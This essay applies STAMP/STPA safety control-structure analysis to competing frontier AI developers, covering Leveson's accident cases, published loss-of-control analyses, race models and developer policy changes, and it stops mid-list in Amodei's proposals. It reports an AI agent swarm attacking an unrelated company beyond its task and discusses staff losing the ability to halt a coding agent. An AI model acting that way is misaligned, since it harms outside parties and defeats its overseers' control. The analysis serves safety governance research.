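# Missing top-level controllers in the control structure for competing frontier AI developers

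## What is a safety control structure, and when is a controller missing from it?

A safety control structure is a diagram of who constrains whom in a hazardous activity. Safety engineers draw it as a hierarchy, usually with legislatures and regulators near the top, company management below them, and the physical or technical process at the bottom. Laws, rules and commands pass down the hierarchy, and information about what is happening passes back up. Engineers have drawn these diagrams for aircraft, military operations and public water supplies. More recently, some researchers have drawn them for AI, though most of the AI diagrams cover only a single company.

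Managers at each frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability) can hold their own engineers to a rule. But these companies compete, some are based in rival states, and it is not obvious that anyone has the power to hold all of them to one safety rule. In safety engineering terms, the top-level controller may be missing. Whether it is missing depends on what counts as a controller, which safety engineering defines fairly exactly.

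### An accident in which nothing broke

The accident model behind the diagrams is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which comes from Nancy Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Leveson argues that the older way of explaining accidents gives little help when every part does its job and a loss happens anyway. It treats an accident as a chain of events, typically beginning with a part that fails. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers then try to break the chain with better metal, a barrier or a backup, which Leveson accepts works for fairly simple machinery.

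One of her examples is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed heat from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should hold every setting and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings, as specified. The catalyst happened to have just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere.

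No component failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped, and a second computer with the same instructions would have held the water flow at the same low rate. The plant lacked an enforced constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts flowing into the reactor. To meet that constraint, the software would always have to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the book-length version of the theory, adds that the designers could have used a mechanical interlock to keep the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed.

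STAMP generalises from cases like this. In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing enforces a safety constraint, which is a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. A broken part is one of several reasons a constraint may go unenforced.

On this view, safety is an emergent property of the whole system, arising from how its parts interact. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench and estimate how often it will meet its specification, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what plant it sits in. Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but less safe in the mall. Decisions inside organisations can likewise look sensible given local pressures and still be unsafe for the larger system, because their safety depends on what people elsewhere decide. This is a large part of the reason to want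 a controller above several companies as well as one inside each.

### The hierarchy

Leveson's generic diagram follows the pattern of a regulated American industry such as air transport. Congress and the state legislatures are at the top. They pass laws, set up and fund regulators, and learn the results from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents. Regulators share the next level with industry associations, unions, insurers and courts. This level produces regulations, certification, standards and the threat of litigation. Company management translates these into policy and budgets, which project and operations managers translate into procedures. At the bottom, human operators and automated controllers act on the process itself. Information travels back up through test results, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers.

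A safety control structure has two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer controls the design, but airlines operate the aircraft. The manufacturer therefore has to tell the airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly the aircraft, and the airlines have to report back on how it performs.

A safety control structure does not have to include a government regulator. Leveson states that the only requirement is an appropriate distribution of responsibility for safety throughout the structure. She would much rather company management took that responsibility, because it directly controls design and operations, with government stepping in when companies are unwilling or unable to do so. To show that a controller is missing, an analyst would have to find a safety constraint that nobody at any level enforces, and the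 absence of a regulator does not establish that by itself.

### One control loop, and the conditions for control

Every link between two levels of the hierarchy is a feedback loop. In one of the simplest loops, a thermostat is the controller, switching on the heating is its control action, and the temperature reading is its feedback. The thermostat also contains a process model, which is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. This model includes little more than the current temperature and the set temperature. The manager of an oil refinery needs a much richer model, including how well staff have maintained the safety equipment and whether they follow the rules. The oil company's chief executive knows less about any one refinery but needs a view across all of them.

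Leveson takes her conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who published them in 1956. A controller needs all four:

- **Goal.** It must have something to maintain. In STAMP this is the safety constraint that the controller is responsible for.
- **Action.** It must be able to affect the state of the system.
- **Model.** It must be, or contain, a model of the system.
- **Observability.** It must be able to find out what state the system is in.

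Delays also make control harder. Commands take time to arrive, the process takes time to respond, and measurements may come only at intervals. These delays can be very long in a legislature or a standards body. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change, which may leave them behind current technology. The usual remedy is to delegate control to lower levels, which get their information sooner, and she thinks fast-moving technology may force lower levels to supplement or modify the controls they receive from above. Delegation seems a better remedy inside one organisation than among rivals, because each rival sees mostly its own part of the process.

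The four conditions and the time lag can be used to test any proposed controller above AI developers, whether a government, a treaty body, an authority over computer chips or a court. Does it have the safety constraint as its goal? Can it act on every developer that matters? Is its understanding of them roughly right, and can it find out when that understanding is wrong? Can it do all this before the hazard turns into a loss? Lag is more a matter of degree, but each of Ashby's conditions is necessary, so a candidate that clearly fails one is unlikely to work as the controller, however well it meets the others.

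It helps to know what the test does not ask. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, warn against confusing control with obedience. A downward arrow in the diagram means that someone has a channel for giving an instruction, and whether anyone follows it is a separate question that the analysis takes up later. Nor is influence the same as control. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but the authority still runs the other way. (Lobbying, in Leveson's diagram, is an upward arrow. It may well change what a legislature does, and it is still feedback.)

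### Looking for gaps before the accident

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the four-step method for applying it before an accident occurs.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses people care about, such as deaths, and then the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Inverting the hazard "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" gives the safety constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure and assigns each controller its responsibilities.

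The third step goes through the control actions one at a time and asks when each would create a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, and the handbook illustrates them with the automatic brakes on an airliner:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic-brake example |
|---|---|
| The controller withholds an action the system needs | No braking as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing |
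| The controller gives an action that creates a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, counting braking too weakly or too much to one side as varieties of the second kind. Whether a command is safe depends on its context, so one cannot judge a brake command without knowing whether the aircraft is landing or taking off.

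In the fourth step, analysts ask why any of this would happen, and why a good command might not take effect. Suppose an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels skim over the water without spinning up. The brake computer uses wheel speed as a sign of touchdown, so its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The computer does not brake, even though it and the sensors are working. The method has been fairly stable since the handbook came out. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the same four steps and adds a more formal procedure for the last one, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there.

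STPA is a worst-case method, so it can show that nobody enforces a constraint, but not how likely that gap is to end in disaster. In the third step, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, and the handbook's format for each one begins with its source, the controller that gives or withholds the command. A missing controller cannot be a source, so this step will not reveal it unless the analyst has already put an empty box for it in the diagram. The analyst has to find the gap in the second step, by checking whether each constraint has a controller responsible for it. The handbook tells reviewers to check responsibilities for conflicts and gaps, and to check that every physical process has at least one controller. It treats a process without one as often, but not always, a sign of a mistake.

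### Missing or inadequate

Leveson lists what can go wrong at each level of the hierarchy: missing constraints (which she describes as "unassigned responsibility for safety"), inadequate commands, commands that people below do not carry out, and poor feedback. A missing controller corresponds to the first of these problems, and an inadequate controller to the others.

A controller is missing when no one has both the responsibility and the authority to enforce a given safety constraint. Leveson borrows an example from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. In an iron and steel plant, a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal stopped working and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Both departments had managers, but no one was responsible for the signal on the boundary between them. The loss of an American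 Milstar satellite involved a similar gap. A data tape for the launch vehicle's software contained a typing error, and each group involved in testing had assumed that some other group was running the software with the actual tape.

A controller is inadequate when it exists but lacks the goal, the powers, the information or the speed to enforce the constraint. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were responsible for controlling the reactor and had the switches to do it, but they lacked accurate feedback. The control panel indicated that a valve had responded to a command when it had not, because the indicator tracked the electrical signal to the valve rather than the valve's position. In Ashby's terms, the observability condition failed, so the operators' process model was wrong.

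An inadequate controller can be repaired with a better sensor, wider powers or a faster procedure, but when the controller is missing, somebody who already has authority over everyone involved must assign the job. The steel plant had such a person higher up in management. Leveson cites a suggestion by another researcher, Faverge, that this kind of problem grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. Competing companies in rival states may have no common manager at all, which would make their problem different in kind from the steel plant's as well as more severe.

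Air traffic control is an example of filling such a gap among competitors. Leveson and Thomas point out that if every airline chose its own times and routes, there might be chaos when everyone tried to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. No airline can fix this alone, since it commands only its own aircraft. A controller above all the airlines is therefore responsible for keeping aircraft apart and getting as many as possible through the system, and some flights take a worse route than they would have chosen. Adding controllers does not always improve things. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other the controller. Leveson notes that if both had followed the same one, the aircraft would have missed each other.

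The line between a missing controller and an inadequate one is less clear than the definitions suggest. If a body is responsible for keeping an industry safe but can only give advice, one could call it an inadequate controller or say that the real controller is missing. One reasonable way to decide is to consider one constraint and one set of companies at a time. If the body has some authority over all of the companies but too little, it is inadequate. If no one has any authority over some of them, the controller is missing for any constraint that must bind them all.

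A constraint can also be enforced when a controller is missing. The interlock on the reactor valves would have enforced one just by being there, with nobody in charge of it, and Leveson counts culture and self-interest among the social controls that can have a similar effect. Anyone who argues that competing developers are unsafe because nobody stands above them therefore has to show both that the controller is missing and that nothing else enforces the constraints. How well such controls hold up under competitive pressure matters too.

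### Where the system stops

All of this depends on where the analyst first draws the system boundary, the line between what the analysis treats as controllable and what it treats as environment. The analyst has to choose this line because a system, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, is an abstraction that the analyst conceives. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills people depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city's location, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard and goes inside the boundary, while the wind stays outside as part of the worst case the plant has to be ready for.

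Whether an analysis reveals a missing controller can depend on where it draws the system boundary. If the boundary encloses only one airline, other airlines' aircraft are part of the environment, like weather. If it encloses the whole airspace, separation between aircraft becomes a constraint on the system that someone has to enforce. An analysis of a single AI developer likewise treats the developer's rivals as part of the environment. Even an excellent analysis of this kind cannot find a missing controller above the developer and its rivals, because the rivals are outside the system boundary.

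The handbook advises including the parts of the system over which its designers have some control. Those parts are usually clear for a bridge or an aircraft, but an industry spread across rival states has no designer. "Some control" has to include control that somebody could build, since Leveson and Thomas also recommend starting STPA before a design exists. If it covered only existing control, the rivals would be part of the environment, and no controller above them could count as missing. Including possible control means that two analysts who disagree about whether, say, a treaty is achievable will draw different boundaries and reach different diagnoses from the same facts.

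In her book, Leveson allows an analyst to study one part of a control structure and treat the rest as its environment, provided the analyst has first identified the hazards of the whole system and works downward from there. The boundary then depends largely on the hazard. If the hazard is a dangerous AI system that any one of several developers could produce, a boundary around only one developer is too small.

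## What do published control-structure analyses of frontier AI show above the developer?

Most published control-structure analyses of frontier AI draw the system boundary around one company, or around one control loop inside a company. They therefore cover who controls an AI system inside a developer in much more detail than who controls the developer. A few show something above the company, usually a single box with little detail.

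### Boundaries around one company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of governance inside a developer. It examines how staff at a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own codebase could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a composite, assembled mainly from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safety arrangements, together with laws already in force. The analysis places the system boundary at the edge of the organisation.

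They admit that this choice seems to understate the stakes, but they explain that society is a separate stakeholder, one level up, that feels the effects of what the company produces. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They argue that analysing both kinds of loss together would blur the boundary and produce an analysis too diffuse to turn into requirements.

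That is a sensible reason for a study of one company's internal controls. But it means the study starts from losses the company's own stakeholders care about, whereas Leveson recommends starting from the hazards of the whole system. The analysis therefore identifies no need for a rule that would also bind the company's competitors.

An earlier study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), has a similar scope. It models the relationships between users and teams, AI components and organisational processes. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it concentrates on the loss of proprietary information, which is again a loss to the company. Mylius points out that STPA's hierarchy lets an analyst work at several levels of abstraction, so the method itself does not limit the analysis to the company.

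In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse an even smaller unit, a single loop in which a human controller sends commands to a process containing an AI and gets feedback from it. They consider this loop only while the system is in operation. They sketch how such loops could be stacked, with management, executives, regulators and the legal system in the layers above, and how neighbouring systems could affect one another, but they leave both out of their analysis. They also list systems with no single controller among the cases they have not yet fully addressed, and competing developers in rival states may well be such a system. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to scan chat messages for bomb threats, a case in which there is little question about who is in charge.

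### Missing controllers inside the developer

Even with the boundary at the company's edge, Carlucci and colleagues find missing controllers. They turn up inside the company rather than above it.

This part of the study used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that works from documents describing how a system should run. STECA needs a "concept of operations", which sets out the intended controllers, their powers and their sources of information. AI developers do not publish one, so the study compiled one from the companies' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, plus California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the EU AI Act. It then converted this into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. Where the sources did not identify one of these, the entry is "absent" instead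 of a guess. Checking the table for gaps and inconsistencies produced about 50 items.

The public documents describe the lower levels fairly densely. They go into some detail about access controls, automated monitoring, code review and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running the agent. They are much thinner on governance. These are the governance entries, in simplified wording:

| Control action | Named controller | Feedback to that controller |
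|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access | None | None stated |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and produce quarterly summaries | None | None stated |
| Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model if confidence in it drops far enough | None | None stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident, via the internal response process |
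| Authorise temporary deployment before a full audit is complete | Executive-level safety officer | None stated |
| Authorise or restrict capability levels, training intensity and deployment scope | Executive-level safety officer | None stated |

Four control actions have no named executor. SB 53 requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who produces them. The gap over pausing is probably more serious. The documents say that a company can pull a model back if its confidence drops far enough, but not who decides that it has. Lower in the control structure, the documents also name the mechanisms that enforce access rules and sandbox limits, but not who writes those rules and limits.

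The paper also reports that the public record names someone who may expand deployment but nobody who may contract it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, in which the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. The finding is better supported for models already in use, because withdrawing one falls under the pause authority, which nobody holds. In either case, the safety officer has powers but no stated feedback, so the most senior controller in the model, as described, fails Ashby's observability condition.

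The paper cautions that a company may have assigned these jobs internally without disclosing it, so their absence from the public record does not establish that nobody does them. The composite model also has fewer roles than real developers name. The paper's source list mentions OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board-level oversight at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the model's fifteen controllers include no committee or board. A gap in the composite is therefore a good reason to ask a particular company about that role, but weaker evidence that the company lacks it.

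All fifteen controllers are inside the company. The regulator appears only as the recipient of incident reports. The analysis sets its boundary below the regulator, so the table omits the regulator's powers and is not evidence of how large or small they are.

Their recommendations do extend beyond the boundary. They want regulators to consider requiring developers to regularly report operational figures, such as how long it takes to intervene after an alert. The public would see aggregated or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, perhaps a national AI safety institute, would see the full data in confidence. This would add a feedback channel upward from the company, which would help a controller that already had the power to act but would not create such a controller.

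### What writers put above the company

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general argument for extending the analysis above the developer. The designers of an AI system rarely control every condition that could contribute to an accident, so an analysis limited to their responsibilities may leave some hazards that nobody is assigned to control. Dobbe therefore wants hazard analysis to shape the institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. He quotes the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen on the need to represent "all levels of society" in the control structure for each kind of hazard.

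Dobbe's cases mostly involve one organisation answering to one country's institutions. One of them is SyRI, a Dutch government system that built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud. In the related childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe applies the four conditions of control to the affair. The government could act on the families, but it worked from illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safety constraint to maintain. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled SyRI and its legislation unlawful. The state had controlled its own system badly, but the court had authority over the state and used it, so this control structure had a top-level controller.

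In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies the argument to general-purpose AI, in response to the International AI Safety Report that 96 experts had just published. He objects to the report's definition of a system as one or more AI models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, because it leaves out users and organisations, and therefore interventions such as bans, working protocols and training requirements. He also doubts that the product-safety standards behind the EU AI Act are enough on their own, because they mostly concern technical measures. He notes that the report mentions competitive pressure as a reason companies give risk management a lower priority, but he does not draw the competitors in a control structure.

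In his reply, Dobbe says that nobody can properly state a safety constraint for an AI model without knowing the context in which people will use it. A general-purpose model has no single context, and he calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. If he is right, a controller above all the developers might lack a definite goal, which Ashby's conditions require. The objection seems weaker for constraints on how developers behave. A stolen model is dangerous whatever its customers were using it for, so a rule about keeping models secure could be the same for every developer.

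Two papers from the summer of 2026 also include institutions in the analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA using algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use. Its concept of a control structure extends up to formal complaint channels and regulatory frameworks, but it covers the governance of algorithms in use rather than competition among frontier developers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise presents STAMP as a way to include regulation and management. Most of STAMP's record comes from other industries, and the paper reasonably lists as an open question whether the method's usefulness carries over to AI systems at all.

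*Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control*, an essay partly named after Leveson's book, sketches a control structure for frontier AI with society above the companies. The diagram, which the author calls ridiculously simplified, has an AI agent and its user at the bottom. Above them are research and development, deployment and monitoring, then company leadership, and then "society", which covers regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. The author adds in passing that there might be more than one company. The author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024 and now does similar work at the Future of Life Foundation. Some of the modelling at the institute started from Leveson's generic diagram, but the essay does not describe the conclusions.

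That aside matters because, with several companies below it, the society box would have to hold them all to the same constraint. A regulator, a court and an insurer do not form a single controller, especially when they belong to different countries. The author acknowledges that regulators may lack the capacity for the necessary analysis and foresight, that companies may lobby or capture them, and that official oversight may be too slow for a fast-moving field. These are all faults of an inadequate controller. The essay does not raise the possibility that nobody has authority over every company, which is easy to overlook in a diagram with a single box at the top.

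*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* includes several developers and rival states among its fourteen kinds of controller, though it is an unreviewed chapter on a personal website and carries little weight as evidence. It places the United States, China, and the European Union with other states side by side. Below them are investors, perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and the suppliers of computing power. At the top is a "global polity", which the chapter describes as diffuse and slow, and as the source of legitimacy on which most of the other controllers depend. Legitimacy influences governments, but no one can issue an order in the name of the global polity that Washington and Beijing both have to obey. By Leveson and Thomas's distinction between influence and control, the top position is therefore vacant, even though the chapter gives it a label.

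The same chapter claims that no outside party can enforce the safety frameworks that developers publish. This looks too sweeping, because SB 53 requires developers to publish such frameworks and to report incidents. These duties are still much narrower than a duty to keep to one safety constraint.

### The nearest published statement of the diagnosis

Barrett and colleagues come closest to saying that top-level controllers are missing, although they left the layers above the company out of scope. In one of their loss scenarios, a company lacks safety constraints because nobody above it supplied any. This could happen because AI develops faster than regulation, or because official guidance is too vague to apply. Collective action problems may mean that no single actor feels responsible for setting constraints. Governments may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and several developers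 in one country may fail to agree on common standards.

They also suggest that agreement may be mathematically impossible, citing Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of fairness conditions at once. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the theorem also applies to every national legislature, and legislatures still pass safety laws. Their other point is that governments and companies know different things about what AI systems can do, which seems a more practical barrier to agreement.

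The rest of the scenario is plausible, but the paper presents it as one item in what it calls a non-exhaustive list of ways control could fail. The paper did not draw the layers above the company and find a controller missing there.

### Different analysts, different diagrams

If someone did draw those layers, another analyst might draw them differently. Carlucci and colleagues warn that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and different sets of hazards, because deciding what counts as a controller takes judgement. In their view the methods leave those judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. They present their own results as one defensible application of each method. (They also used a language model to help go through the source material, and checked its output by hand.)

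The paper's STECA model of the composite company has fifteen controllers, while its STPA diagram of the same company has three: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the coding agent. The society-wide chapter has only fourteen kinds of controller for the entire political economy of AI. The number of controllers shown at a level depends heavily on how closely the analyst chose to examine it. If a diagram shows no controller at the top, there may be none, or the analyst may only have been interested in something else.

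Choosing what to put at the top of the control structure can also be political. Dobbe warns in his 2022 chapter that system safety methods always redraw and impose power relationships, and he asks analysts to be explicit about this. An analyst who draws an empty box for an international authority suggests that one should exist, while leaving it out takes the present division of power for granted. American and Chinese officials might disagree about what belongs at the top, and using STPA more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

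For this reason, a claim that a controller is missing is better supported by identifying, for each constraint, who has authority over each company than by pointing to a diagram. Two people who draw very different diagrams should still be able to agree on who has authority in most cases.

### Finding or inference?

Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues report that a controller is missing above competing developers. Their diagrams end too low to show whether one is missing, so the lack of this finding is not evidence against the diagnosis. They identify gaps in the public record of how developers govern themselves and list reasons why constraints from above might not arrive. The claim that a top-level controller is missing is an inference, and it depends on facts about authority that the diagrams do not contain.

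The United States has no general authority over how a Chinese company trains its models in China, and the reverse is also true. None of these analyses identifies a body that can give binding orders to developers in both countries. This conclusion follows from ordinary facts about jurisdiction alone, and the control-structure diagram mainly helps to show which control function is missing.

It is harder to argue that the controller is missing for developers in the same country, because they share a government that can legislate for all of them. If that government acts too late or too vaguely, it is an inadequate controller rather than a missing one. Much of what Barrett and colleagues describe is inadequate control of this kind, as are the regulatory failures in the risk-modelling essay. The published work therefore supports the claim that developers have weak controllers above them more than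 the claim that they have none.

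## How does a race between developers, or between states, appear in the diagram?

In a control-structure diagram, a race appears as several control loops side by side, one for each developer, with no higher controller connected to all of them. Each company's managers direct their own training runs and see their own test results. But the chance of a catastrophe depends on what all the companies do, so a safety constraint on that chance has to apply to their joint behaviour.

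Suppose each careless developer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the public will accept at most 5 points. Either of two developers could be careless without exceeding the limit, but not both. One of them has to be careful, and there is no controller above them to decide which.

### Several controllers, one risk

Leveson calls this an overlap area, where two controllers influence the same thing and their actions can conflict. She cites Leplat's finding that 67% of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked alongside each other, although those areas were a small share of the total.

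In one of her cases, American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, while an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, but the controller for the area north of it thought the surveillance officer was tracking aircraft there too. The two bases had a common commander, but far above them in the chain of command.

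In cases like this, the controllers want the same outcome but misunderstand each other, so better communication would help. Competing developers can understand each other perfectly and still create a hazard, because each wants to finish first. Leveson's account of coordination explains why the shared risk needs someone in charge of it, but it covers controllers with conflicting goals less fully.

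According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's chief executive has argued that companies need shared safety standards because they don't know enough about one another's practices. In STPA terms, each developer's process model has to include its rivals, and that part may be poor. If managers continue a risky training run because they wrongly believe a competitor is about to overtake them, the analyst would record that belief in the fourth step as a reason for an unsafe control action.

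### Drift under competitive pressure

A race can also weaken precautions that a company already has. Leveson takes this idea from Jens Rasmussen, who argued that major accidents often follow a gradual migration toward the limits of safe behaviour under competitive pressure to cut costs. People look for cheaper and faster ways of working, and most of their changes seem harmless at the time.

Leveson's example is the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The company and its Indian subsidiary had stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A worker then left out a safety disk while washing pipes. She argues that, given the state of the plant, another mistake would have set off the accident if this one hadn't. A similar leak the year before had done much less harm.

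Rasmussen thought this drift came from a search for efficiency rather than from chance, so it should be predictable and perhaps controllable. An organisation can keep adapting safely while it stays within its safety constraints, but unless something enforces them, it will tend to test where they lie and sometimes cross them. A controller above several competitors could enforce the same constraints on all of them.

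Two company safety policies now set limits that depend partly on competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

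The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

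These clauses look like Rasmussen's migration written into policy, since one company's lapse can loosen another's rules. But there is a reasonable argument for them, which is that a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one, and the world might be no safer. This argument depends heavily on how much a company gains by going fast and how much danger it adds.

### A race in numbers

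In an invented example, two developers each choose to be careful or fast. A lead in AI is worth 100 to whoever gets it. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of getting the lead, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each fast developer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which each developer would lose 400, whoever caused it.

If only A is fast, A expects 80 from the lead and loses 5% of 400, or 20, to the risk. That leaves A with 60. B expects 20 from the lead and loses the same 20, so B gets nothing. If both are fast, each expects 50 from the lead and loses 40 to the risk. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

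| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

A gains 10 by going fast, whether B also goes fast (10 instead of 0) or not (60 instead of 50). B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 10 each, although they could have had 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

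More generally, if a fast developer beats a careful one with probability *p*, going fast raises the expected value of the lead by 100*p* − 50, but the developer loses 20 from the added risk. The net gain is 100*p* − 70, which is 10 when *p* is 0.8. When *p* is below 0.7, the gain is negative and neither developer would want to race.

Fear of catastrophe can also end the race. With *p* at 0.8, going fast adds 30 to the expected value of the lead. If a developer would lose *L* in a catastrophe, the added risk raises its expected loss by 0.05*L*, which is more than 30 once *L* is above 600. If both developers believe they would lose more than 600 in a catastrophe, both will be careful without a controller, a treaty or any trust in each other. If only one believes this, it will be careful while the other goes fast.

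So the absence of a controller produces a race only if the developers also value the lead highly enough compared with what they think they could lose. Their calculation excludes losses to everyone else, so every payoff in the table would stay the same even if a catastrophe harmed the public a thousand times more than it harmed the developers.

A controller could stop this race by imposing a penalty of more than 10 for going fast, provided it could detect the behaviour and penalise both developers. If it could penalise only A, then A would be careful, and its payoff would fall from 10 to 0 while B's would rise from 10 to 60. A would have good reason to complain, but the chance of a catastrophe would still fall from 10% to 5%, so restraining one developer has some value in this example.

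The result depends on the assumption that each fast developer adds the same amount of risk. Suppose instead that the first developer to go fast adds 8 points and the second only 2. Going fast against a careful rival now yields 48, slightly less than the 50 from also being careful. Against a fast rival, being careful yields −12 and going fast still yields 10. Each developer would now prefer to be careful if it were confident the other would be, and would race only if it feared the other would go fast.

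Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence has this second structure, which they call a trust dilemma. If they are right, reliable information about a rival's restraint might be enough without a penalty. Such information would not help in the original prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from going fast is still 10 when a rival is known to be careful.

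### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an earlier model with a less encouraging result about information. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

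Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's win without a disaster is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" toward that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. To overtake, the team behind would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the other team would cut its safety and win.

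The leader's safety shrinks toward zero as its lead does. The exact values mean little, since nobody measures safety on this scale, but the pattern is a reason to worry about close races. In the model, more teams and more enmity can also increase the danger.

Surprisingly, the risk also rises as teams learn more about each other's skill and their own. It is lowest when they know neither. A team that knows the race is close can see how much safety it must give up to win, while a team that knows nothing would be accepting extra danger that might not change who wins.

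This information is about capability, but an outside inspector could instead report on whether a company is keeping to its precautions. The trust dilemma suggests that reports on precautions could reduce racing. In practice, the two kinds of information may be hard to separate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now assesses Anthropic's safety practices, but in November 2026 it also published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Those findings might alarm a regulator into acting or a competitor into speeding up.

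### The call to slow down

By September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was describing the problem in similar terms. He wrote that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and that companies had to slow how fast they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their assigned task. He thought a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage.

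He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
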